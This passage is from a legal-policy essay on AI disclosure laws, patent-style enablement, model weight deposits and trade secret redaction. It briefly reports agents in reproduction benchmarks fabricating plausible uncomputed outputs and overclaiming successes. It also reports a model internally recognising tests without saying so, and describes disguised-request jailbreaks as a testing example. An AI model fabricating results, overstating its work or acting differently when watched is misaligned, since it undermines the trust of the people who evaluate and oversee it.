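*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of whether agents could rebuild the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The papers' authors helped divide the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best agent scored 21.0 per cent on average, and on a subset of the papers the agents did not outperform people with doctorates in the field.

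*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the value of disclosure, because it sorts papers by what their authors released. It tests one central result from each of 100 papers from a leading 2025 conference. An agent succeeds only if its own experiment produces the same number, within a tolerance.

| What the papers' authors released | Share reproduced by the best agent |
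|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code (the data were public) | 15% |

Each row covers only 33 or 34 papers, and the difference between the first two rows for the strongest agent overall could be due to chance. The drop from the first row to the last is less likely to be. The last row is also the most similar to a patent, because a patent's reader gets a description and has to write the code.

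These figures understate what the best agents could do in late 2026. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and ran each of their four agents only once per paper. The failures also look fixable. Unsuccessful runs used an average of 29 per cent of their available computing time, and the most common mistake was to write the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. As a rough human comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code.

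Agents seem to struggle with other sciences too. *PRBench* (2026) tests them on physics papers. The best agent scored 34 per cent, and none reproduced a paper from start to finish. The agents often understood the method but got the numbers wrong, and some produced plausible outputs that they had not computed. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) covers several disciplines and reruns each agent's work in a clean environment before grading it, which should catch such fabrication.

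All of this work is far below the scale of a frontier model. The experiments that Salunkhe and colleagues chose each needed at most 96 chip-hours, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to turn V3-Base into R1.

If agents become ordinary tools of the field, patent applicants will probably be able to write less, because work that once counted as undue experimentation may become routine, as antibody screening did in *Wands*. But an applicant who relies on this faces the trade-off in *Ex parte Husain*, because it is hard to claim as an invention something that any reader's agent could have supplied. *Amgen* may also be an obstacle, because the Supreme Court objected to making readers search by trial and error, which they would still be doing through their agents.

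An agent can write missing code and try out missing settings. However capable it is, it cannot work out from a vague report which data the developer used, or how often the model helped with a poison during testing, because those are facts about what happened at the company. The more a disclosure law covers such facts, the less a skilled reader can make up for what a developer leaves out.

Agents might be more useful as examiners. Patent offices judge a disclosure by reading it, but a regulator could give one to a set of agents and see whether they can follow it. In RECLAIM, running the agents cost about $66 for each confirmed success. The regulator would need to check their work, since the agents claimed 128 successes and the audit confirmed 73 of their runs. A success would be quite strong evidence that the disclosure is adequate, but a failure would not prove that it is poor, since the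 best agent failed on most papers even when given the code, data and weights.

### The weights

A model with a trillion two-byte parameters takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Two bytes can represent 65,536 values, so each parameter can be printed as a number of up to five digits followed by a space. At six characters a number and 3,000 characters a page, the printout would be two billion pages long. Someone who read a page a minute without stopping would need about 3,800 years to finish it.

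A person reading a model's weights would learn almost nothing, because the effect of each number depends on many others. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program and explains why this is hard. A single neuron, one of the network's small computing units, can contribute to several unrelated computations. The parts of the network also pass information through a shared channel that is too narrow to keep everything separate. Two parts can therefore appear strongly connected in the weights even though they are never active together in practice. Turner and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, had to study this in a single-layer model, which is far simpler than any commercial model.

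The weights enable a skilled person to make and use the model better than any description could. With the weights and the architecture code, an engineer with enough chips could run the developer's exact model the same day, rather than an approximate copy. In patents, enabling and teaching usually go together, but a developer who disclosed the weights and code could fully enable others while teaching them very little.

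### The learned mechanisms

Interpretability researchers try to work out what computations a model has learned. Developers' own research teams would be best placed to give a complete account, because they have the weights, the training data and plenty of compute. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms fully, but now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult. Some of Anthropic's monitoring already relies on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

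Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It would be odd for a law to make a model's release conditional on an explanation that two leading teams no longer treat as their main aim, although a change of priorities does not prove that the original goal is impossible.

Some researchers are much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that the field misread its early evidence and that most neurons are fairly easy to understand. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90 per cent of neurons had one main job when their positive and negative responses were counted separately, and only 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. By comparison, in 2023, researchers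 on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons by their most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the Qwen3-32B figures depend on what one counts as a single job.

Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how well short written descriptions capture what neurons do. Given only a neuron's description, another model distinguished passages that triggered the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong responses with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions are informative but incomplete. Even a perfect description of every neuron would not by itself explain why the model refused one request and answered another. Such an explanation would also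 need to cover how the neurons work together.

People outside the leading companies can't tell whether these results and methods apply to the models that most need explaining, because those models' architectures are secret. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work and regrets this uncertainty, but thinks at least some of the work probably carries over. Design facts may therefore be worth disclosing partly to help outsiders judge which findings about open models apply to closed ones.

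Partial explanations can still be useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn a language model's internal activity into text, and another to reconstruct the activity from that text. If the reconstruction is close, the text must have carried much of the information. When Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward text that is faithful or easy to interpret, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. The explanations cover only what a model represents at a particular moment, so they fall far short of a full description of the model.

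Patent law would not require any of this, as the penicillin example showed. In a 1911 case about a rubber tyre that resisted tilting, the Supreme Court held that a patentee "may be baldly empirical". Seymore's *Uninformative Patents* gives a more recent example, *In re Cortright* (1999), in which an inventor had found that Bag Balm, an ointment for cows' udders, could restore hair on bald people. The patent application explained how much to rub in and when to expect results, but offered only speculation about why it worked. The Patent Office rejected the claim, but the appeal court reversed that decision because the inventor did not have to know how the treatment worked.

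Seymore argues that this rule suited an age of paper clips and valve gaskets, whose workings a skilled person could see by looking at them, but suits modern chemicals badly. He objects that it leaves the public with a "cookbook recipe" and gives inventors no reason to find out more. Anyone else who wants to investigate has to experiment, and may need the patentee's permission. His objection applies more strongly to a closed model, whose internals outsiders cannot examine.

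The main argument for the rule is that a stricter one would delay disclosure or drive inventors to secrecy. Seymore would address this by letting inventors file early and add the explanation as they learn more. That is a sensible model for AI too. A law could require developers to publish what they know about why a safeguard works, state what they don't know, and update both. It would have to rely on tests where developers can't explain a safeguard, as drug regulation often does when nobody knows how a medicine works.

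### Depositing a model

Patent law has accepted samples of things that words cannot adequately describe. In *In re Argoudelis* (1970), the applicants had obtained new antibiotics from a microorganism found in soil. They could describe how to grow it and extract the antibiotics, but no written instructions would reliably lead someone else to the same strain in nature. So before applying, they deposited a culture with a government laboratory. The Patent Office objected that the public could not get the culture on the filing date. The appeal court held that it was enough for the office to have access during examination and for the public to have access once the patent issued.

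Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, an applicant deposits one sample with a recognised institution, and every member state accepts it for its own patent procedure. The institution must keep the sample for at least 30 years, and for at least five years after the latest request for it. Under the European Patent Convention, an applicant may limit access to an independent expert until the office grants the patent, and anyone who receives a sample must normally promise to use it only for experiments and not pass it on.

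As with the soil microbe, a reader cannot reproduce a model's exact weights from a description of the process, but the holder can easily supply a copy. In a 2020 issues paper on AI, WIPO asked whether a deposit system for algorithms, similar to the one for microorganisms, would be useful. Some commentators on the European decisions have proposed deposits of training data. A depositary for models could work much like the existing ones, holding the weights, the architecture, the software needed to run the model and the developer's standing instructions to it.

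| What an outsider might want to do | Whether deposited weights would be enough |
|---|---|
| Run the model and test its behaviour | Yes, given the accompanying software and enough chips |
| Copy it, or train it further | Yes, and a copy costs almost nothing |
| Confirm that customers get the same model | Only with further checks on the developer's servers |
| Explain why it refuses a request | Partly, using interpretability tools |
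| Find out what data the developer used | Very little |
| Train it again from the beginning, or with one step changed | No |

The first row is the most attractive because an expert with the weights could check the published refusal rate by sending thousands of disguised requests about poisons to the exact model the developer tested. The expert could also examine the model's internal computations, which users of a closed model cannot do. This would take a lot of hardware, since two terabytes of weights alone would fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and processing text would require more. The results might also differ from what customers see, because developers often add separate filters that block some requests and answers.

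Depositing a model's weights would do much less to help someone understand or improve its training. R1's weights were public from the first day, but the engineers at Open-R1 still had to assemble their own data. To make retraining possible, a developer would also have to deposit the data and code, as Ai2 in effect does by publishing them. A commercial developer would then be handing over what is probably its most valuable secret, along with material that may include other people's copyrighted work and personal information.

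Deposit also depends on the exclusive right a patent grants. The owner of a patented microbe can let strangers have samples because the patent stops them from selling what they grow. A developer who relies on secrecy has no such protection, and if the weights leak from the depositary, a court order will not get every copy back. Compulsory deposit would therefore need either a new exclusive right or very tight control over access. Letting some models circulate at all would be a separate danger.

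If access is restricted, the public gets no description of the model and has to rely on the expert's report. For most purposes, the depositary would then be a place for testing models rather than a library. It would also need new deposits often, because developers replace or retrain their models every few months, whereas a frozen culture can represent the same invention for 30 years. Unless each new version were deposited, the expert would soon be testing a model that nobody uses.

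## What disclosure laws require and what firms leave out

The main AI disclosure laws mostly require documents, and none makes developers deposit a copy of each model. A firm that wants to keep something secret can often write a document that reveals very little. How much the laws bring to light therefore depends largely on Premise 4, that someone tests the disclosure and penalises a poor one. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all give officials some power to do this, but officials in the three states have no routine way to see what a developer has left out.

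### Training data in California

California's AB 2013 applies to far more companies than the other state laws. It added *Civil Code section 3111*, which requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California to post documentation about its training data. The requirement covers systems released in 2022 or later, and the deadline for existing systems was 1 January 2026.

The documentation must cover twelve topics. The first four are the datasets' sources or owners, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, roughly how many data points they contain, and the types of data points. The next four concern legal status: whether the datasets include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they include personal information, and whether they include aggregate consumer information. The last four are how the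 developer cleaned or processed the data, when it collected the data, when it first used them, and whether it used synthetic (software-generated) data.

California's AB 2013 exempts systems that only provide security or operate aircraft, and military systems available only to a federal body. It looks like the strictest of the state laws because it has no exemption for trade secrets, but it requires only a "high-level summary". Parker notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law does not define "high-level". A developer asked for its sources could name ten thousand websites or write "publicly available internet data". If the second answer is sufficient, the developer has little need for a trade secret exemption. xAI evidently doesn't want to rely on such an answer being accepted, since it has challenged the law in court, partly on the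 ground that it exposes trade secrets.

AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative committee expected enforcement under the Unfair Competition Law, California's general ban on unlawful business practices. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. If the department brings a case, a court will have to decide how much detail is enough, with much less guidance than patent offices have.

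### Safety frameworks in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) deals with catastrophic risk, covering incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon or escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of this wording. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and reserve the heaviest duties for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

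A large developer must publish two documents. The first is a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does about a model that might pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased weights. The second is a report on each new model, which can be part of the system card. Every frontier developer must include seven basic facts in this report, such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else it did under its framework. Neither document has to describe the model's architecture, training data or other training methods.

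State officials receive some information that the public does not. Large developers send them a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which the laws define narrowly. For example, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights unless it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. All three states exempt these reports from their public records laws.

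| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Time limit for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

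The three laws have almost identical rules on redaction. A developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep the removed text for five years. None of the laws requires the developer to send the government an unredacted framework, but the five-year rule means the text should still exist if the attorney general demands it during an investigation.

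New York's law is slightly more demanding. The governor signed one version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten subjects, whereas California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may also make rules, which could require developers to publish more or to send the office their frameworks. Large developers must file a statement with this office before they operate in the state, but the statement covers only matters such as ownership and contact details.

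The audits in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) come closest to what Premise 4 requires. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the disclosure rules and its own framework. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted text of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises without taking notes. The developer may not make payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

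The audit report describes any material departures from the rules and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays, can therefore see more than the attorney general, the only person entitled to sue.

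The auditor also checks compliance with the law rather than whether the model is safe. A developer whose framework promises little can pass easily.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires firms to disclose much more to regulators than to the public. Article 53 covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which are roughly what American law calls foundation models. Each provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. It must give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

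Annex XI sets out the minimum content of the technical documentation:

- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them
- the type and origin of the data, and how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned them
- the amount of calculation, the training time and the energy used

Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must add to their documentation a detailed description of their evaluations, the results, and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers of open-source models do not have to keep this documentation unless their model is in the systemic-risk class.

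Firms cannot withhold any of this from the AI Office on the grounds that it is a trade secret, but Article 78 requires officials to keep what they receive confidential. The American laws let firms remove trade secrets from the framework, and officials who read it see the same redacted version as everyone else.

The public summary is also more specific than California's. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, providers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list fewer. An author can therefore look for a particular website, but not for a particular book or picture.

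The amendments in the European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect in July 2026. They delayed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, but Your AI Reference describes the core duties on general-purpose models as unchanged. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

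The table below combines American and European duties, so a rule in either jurisdiction is enough to place an item in the first or second column. It leaves out special requests during an investigation, when the Commission may ask for access to the model itself.

| Part of the model | Public | Regulator only | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Nothing | Layout and number of parameters (EU) | Code that would let an outsider run it |
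| Data | Summaries (California, EU) | How the provider selected and cleaned the data (EU) | The data themselves |
| Training recipe | Nothing | Methods and main design choices (EU) | A complete set of instructions |
| Compute | Nothing | Amount of calculation and training time (EU) | A record of abandoned training runs |
| Weights | Nothing | Nothing | The weights |
| Learned mechanisms | Nothing | Nothing | Any account of them |
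| Safety tests and results | Summaries for catastrophic risks (three states) | Detailed results for the most powerful models (EU); summaries on internal use (three states) | Complete records of the tests |

Even the technical documentation the EU requires falls short of the patent standard in Premise 1, because a provider can describe its methods and main choices without giving enough detail for someone else to repeat them. These disclosure laws should be judged by whether they let someone check a developer's claims about its model, since they were not designed to let outsiders rebuild it.

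### What developers publish

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 marked a change in how much leading developers disclosed. In 2020 OpenAI had published GPT-3's parameter count, the datasets in its training mix and the share of each. The GPT-4 report gave no details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing both competition and safety. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani used OpenAI as his example of how the industry was becoming less open.

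OpenAI kept GPT-4's training recipe secret but published selected safety results, including a long account of the risks it had tested for. It reported that the model complied with forbidden requests 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5. More than two years later, SB 53 made roughly the same distinction between what developers must publish and what they can keep secret. California legislators acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so for those firms the law mainly makes an existing practice compulsory.

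AB 2013 requires information that developers had mostly stopped publishing, so the summaries published under it are a better test of whether a legal duty gets firms to reveal more. OpenAI and xAI describe their data sources so broadly that their lists are hard to tell apart, or to distinguish from the one Anthropic published before the law applied. OpenAI lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, according to Popular AI. xAI's categories include public internet data and third-party material. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists public web data, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who had agreed, and data that Anthropic generated itself.

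The developers differ more on dates. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018, and its summary groups the data for its systems together. Anthropic's card gives March 2025 as the cut-off for the web data in one family of models. Anthropic's date is more useful for judging safety tests, because a model may do well on a test whose questions were in its training data. Someone who knows the cut-off can at least pick a test published later.

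OpenAI's patent on Whisper contains much more about training data than these descriptions. But OpenAI chose to patent Whisper, a single model whose weights it had already released. Requiring companies to describe the training data for all their products has so far produced much vaguer disclosures.

The most systematic measure of what firms publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), defines 100 items that a developer could disclose, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and the effects of that use. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 prepared their own reports, and the researchers collected public information on the other six.

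| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The overall average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The two scores are not fully comparable, because the team had changed the questions and made several harder. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld all three in 2025, though it remained one of the highest scorers.

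Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Most companies published tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

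IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that a frontier developer could do the same, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may want to know what they are buying, and does not depend on having the most capable model. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these firms want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

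The total is also a poor measure of how useful a firm's disclosures are, because every item counts equally. Publishing the terms of use adds as many points as describing the data well enough for someone to replicate them. DeepSeek scored only 32, though it had released R1's weights and taught other teams a lot about how to train such a model.

The index gives some support to Premise 4. Its team of academics, who have no legal powers, got firms to reveal more by asking precise questions and publishing the answers. In 2024 the team began asking companies to submit reports, and each company that did so published new information, on average about 17 of the 100 items. But this approach works only while firms choose to cooperate, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025.

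The third edition came out in December 2025, just before AB 2013 and SB 53 began to apply, so it provides a baseline for judging the new laws but no evidence of whether they have worked.

### Redaction, vague wording and narrow scope

A developer can leave out information in at least three ways, and the state laws mainly regulate one of them. Suppose a developer tests how often its model helps with a poison that could kill hundreds of people, and finds that the model refuses every direct request but helps with 12 per cent of requests disguised as fiction.

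The developer could redact the 12 per cent and explain that publishing it would reveal a valuable testing method or encourage misuse. Readers would then know that something was missing and roughly why. They could press the developer about it, and the attorney general could ask for the unredacted version.

A firm could also write that the model "showed strong resistance to harmful requests across a range of conditions". Readers can't tell from this wording that anything has been left out. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a good lawyer might persuade a court that this sentence is misleading. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and "strong" has no agreed meaning.

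The developer could also report only the blunt requests. "The model refused all 500 requests" would be true and precise, and few readers would think to ask about fiction. Developers choose which tests to run and which results go into a summary, so they can narrow the scope of a document before anyone considers redacting it. The laws narrow it further. If the poison could kill only one person, the test would fall outside the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk, and the developer would not have to mention it.

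Redaction is the most visible of these methods, and probably the one developers need least. SB 53 requires a description of how a developer "approaches" each subject and "summaries" of its tests, and a careful author can write both without including a trade secret. If a framework has no redactions, the company's lawyers may simply have kept trade secrets out of the draft.

Vague wording also reduces a developer's legal risk. All three states can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. A promise to delay any model that helps with more than 1 per cent of disguised requests gives the attorney general a clear test to apply, while a promise of "appropriate safeguards" does not. A patent applicant has to disclose more to get a broader right, but a developer that discloses more under these laws mainly increases its risk of a fine.

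### How the checks compare with patent law

A patent examiner reads each specification before granting a patent, but no state official has to read a safety framework or model report before the model goes on sale. A competitor can have a patent cancelled for inadequate disclosure, as happened to Amgen and Ebara. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits under their acts, and in California only the attorney general can recover the penalty. Competitors, customers and researchers can complain, but they cannot bring these cases themselves.

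The penalties also differ. An inventor who discloses too little can lose the whole exclusive right, so the penalty grows with the value of the invention. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and far less for the biggest firms. The developer may still fear bad publicity, but the fine will not persuade it to disclose a secret worth billions. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover is a much stronger deterrent.

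Patent law is less effective at securing disclosure than it may seem, because examiners seldom object to poor disclosure and competitors challenge a patent only when they have a commercial reason. The Illinois auditor will be able to compare what a developer published with the unredacted version, which no patent examiner can do.

California and Illinois also protect employees who report problems, though the RAISE Act does not. Under SB 53, if staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents tell the attorney general that the developer they work for has broken the law, the developer may not punish them. An employee who knows about the disguised requests could report that the published summary is misleading. Such reports may be the best check on vague wording and narrow scope, because only an insider is likely to know what is missing. But they depend on someone being willing to risk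 a career, and the protection does not cover engineers in other jobs who notice the same thing.

Premise 4 is therefore only partly true of the American laws. They penalize firms for failing to produce a required document, and to some extent for producing a false one, but they do very little about documents that are true but uninformative. The EU's rules are stronger on paper because the AI Office can ask for the details and fine a provider that withholds them. The office has had the power to impose fines for only a few months, and because the documentation is confidential, the public will find it hard to tell how well the office uses that power.

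### Limiting what firms may redact

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) criticised draft bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan for letting developers redact anything they thought necessary to protect a trade secret. A safety-testing procedure can qualify as a trade secret, so a developer could lawfully redact the whole description of a new test if a rival could copy it from the basic idea. Firms can also claim trade secrecy for information that wouldn't qualify in court, because nobody is likely to challenge the claim there.

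The first of two changes Hattingh proposed is a limit based on the public interest. A developer could not use trade secrecy to redact information that is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact such information for other reasons, such as national security, and legislators could keep a fixed exemption for things like model weights.

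The second is a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer sends its redactions to the attorney general, with its reasons.
2. The attorney general assesses them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can respond or suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer publishes the revised document.

None of the three states that passed laws adopted either proposal. The New York and Illinois drafts that Hattingh reviewed let the attorney general request an unredacted copy of the safety framework, but neither enacted law does. The Illinois law gives the unredacted text to the auditor instead. Hattingh doubted that private auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to judge trade secret claims. SB 315 partly addresses this by requiring technical expertise and banning financial ties, but an auditor who wants to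 be rehired still has a reason to avoid challenging the developer. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to introduce something like Hattingh's first step.

Both proposals have precedents in other industries. A 1986 federal law requires companies that store hazardous chemicals in the United States to report them. A company that wants to keep a chemical's identity secret must justify this to the Environmental Protection Agency and give the agency the unredacted information. Hattingh notes that members of the public can also petition for a review of the secrecy claim. The company must also reveal the chemical's identity to a doctor who needs it to treat a patient in an emergency.

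Fracking, in which companies pump fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas, shows what happens when the checks are weaker. Many states require companies to list the chemicals in the fluid but let them withhold trade secrets. When the EPA studied a national registry of these lists in 2015, it found that companies had withheld about 11 per cent of the ingredients and that more than 70 per cent of the lists had at least one missing. Some of the trade secret claims were no doubt justified, but a reader who wants to know whether a well could contaminate drinking water needs the whole list, because a missing chemical may be the harmful one.

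California has a stricter rule for fracking than for AI. Its Public Resources Code denies trade secret protection to certain information about fracking fluids, including the identity of the chemicals and health and safety data, though a company can still keep some of its formula secret. Hattingh also mentions Pennsylvania's storage tank rules, which let the state require disclosure of information about public health or the environment even if it is a trade secret. A proposed federal AI liability law would let developers redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would shield developers that disclose from some liability. That bill is closer to the patent bargain than any of the enacted laws, because it offers firms something in return for disclosure.

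Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, oppose the general approach. They agree that trade secrets can obstruct the public's right to know about AI, but they expect exceptions to trade secrecy to be uncertain, too broad, and ineffective. They would rather involve third parties in transparency and make some of them stewards of the public interest.

Hattingh's first proposal seems open to all three complaints. A developer could not easily predict what a court would consider necessary to inform the public reasonably. The exception could also become very broad, because almost everything about how a developer trains a model bears on how it manages risk. If the public needs to know why the model refuses to help with poisons, it might need the full refusal training method. The exception would also do little good if developers still decided for themselves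 when it applied.

Hattingh would probably reply to the first two that nobody can list in advance which information will matter for safety, so a general principle is better than a list that will soon be out of date. The contest procedure is an answer to the third, and it would also reduce the uncertainty as decisions built up. These are reasonable answers, but a small office would need staff who understand both trade secret law and machine learning, and the developer would usually know much more than they did.

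The larger weakness of both proposals is that they deal only with redaction. Hattingh argues that the burden on developers would be modest because they would keep considerable freedom to choose what goes into a framework and how to express it. That freedom also lets them use vague wording and narrow the scope. If redacting became harder, a developer could write less in the first place.

A list of required facts, like the one in California's fracking rule, would deal with this better. For the poison example, legislators or a regulator could require developers to publish the number of requests tested, the proportion that were disguised, how often the model helped with each kind, and whether the test used the same version that customers get. They could add that none of these facts counts as a trade secret. Developers would know what to publish, and could keep the training recipe and the wording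 of the test questions to themselves. But they would also have an incentive to do well on the listed tests at the expense of others. Someone would also have to revise the list often, perhaps with every new generation of models. New York's office already has the power to make such rules, but it would have to drop or rework the ban on trade secret claims, because the RAISE Act lets developers redact trade secrets.

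## Whether the state can force firms to publish trade secrets

An inventor who dislikes the disclosure rules for patents can keep the invention secret instead of patenting it, but a developer that dislikes California's AB 2013 can avoid it only by not offering its system to Californians. According to Premise 5, the state may impose a duty to disclose on such a firm anyway. In the United States, this depends on the Fifth Amendment, which makes the government pay for private property it takes, and the First Amendment, which limits its power to make people speak. Neither rules out compulsory disclosure, but both make some kinds much easier to defend than others.

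### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the clause protects trade secrets if state law treats them as property. It noted that an owner can sell a trade secret or place it in a trust, as with other property.

Publication destroys a trade secret more completely than most government actions destroy property. A farmer who loses half a field to a new road still owns the other half. If the state publishes a company's formula, the company can keep using it but can no longer stop others from doing so, and no court order can make it secret again. The financial loss may be enormous or negligible, depending on how much competitors can do with the information.

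### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

Monsanto had to register each of its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it. To do this, it submitted health, safety and environmental data that it said had cost more than $23.6 million to produce. In 1978 Congress let the EPA release much of this data to the public and consider one company's data when judging a competitor's application, and Monsanto sued.

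The Court focused on whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy when it submitted the data, meaning one that it had good grounds for and had spent money in reliance on. Congress had changed the rules twice, so the answer depended on when Monsanto submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
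|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose data that the company had marked as trade secrets | Yes, if the data were trade secrets and the company did not get adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could disclose most health and safety data | No |

The Court thought that, before 1972, a company in an industry that had long caused public concern should have realised that the government might disclose its data. Between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto could rely on an explicit promise of confidentiality. After 1978, it knew the terms before it submitted anything, and it could choose to sell the pesticide only abroad if it valued secrecy more than the American market.

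In return, the 1978 terms gave a company that registered a new active ingredient ten years during which competitors needed its permission to use its data to support their own applications. For many other data, competitors had to offer to pay.

Monsanto did not get an injunction, even for the data from the middle period. The Constitution allows the government to take property for public use if it pays, so Monsanto had to sue for compensation afterward. The Court also held that the law served a public use, even though its most direct beneficiaries were Monsanto's competitors, because Congress wanted to avoid duplicated research and get new products to market faster.

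Both developers and governments can cite *Monsanto*, because it treats trade secrets as property but lets the government decide in advance how much secrecy a firm may expect.

### Per se and regulatory takings

To tell an ordinary regulation from a taking, courts usually weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had stopped the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower on top of the station. The factors are:

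- the economic impact on the owner
- how far the rule interferes with reasonable investment-backed expectations
- the character of the government's action, including its purpose and how much it resembles a physical seizure

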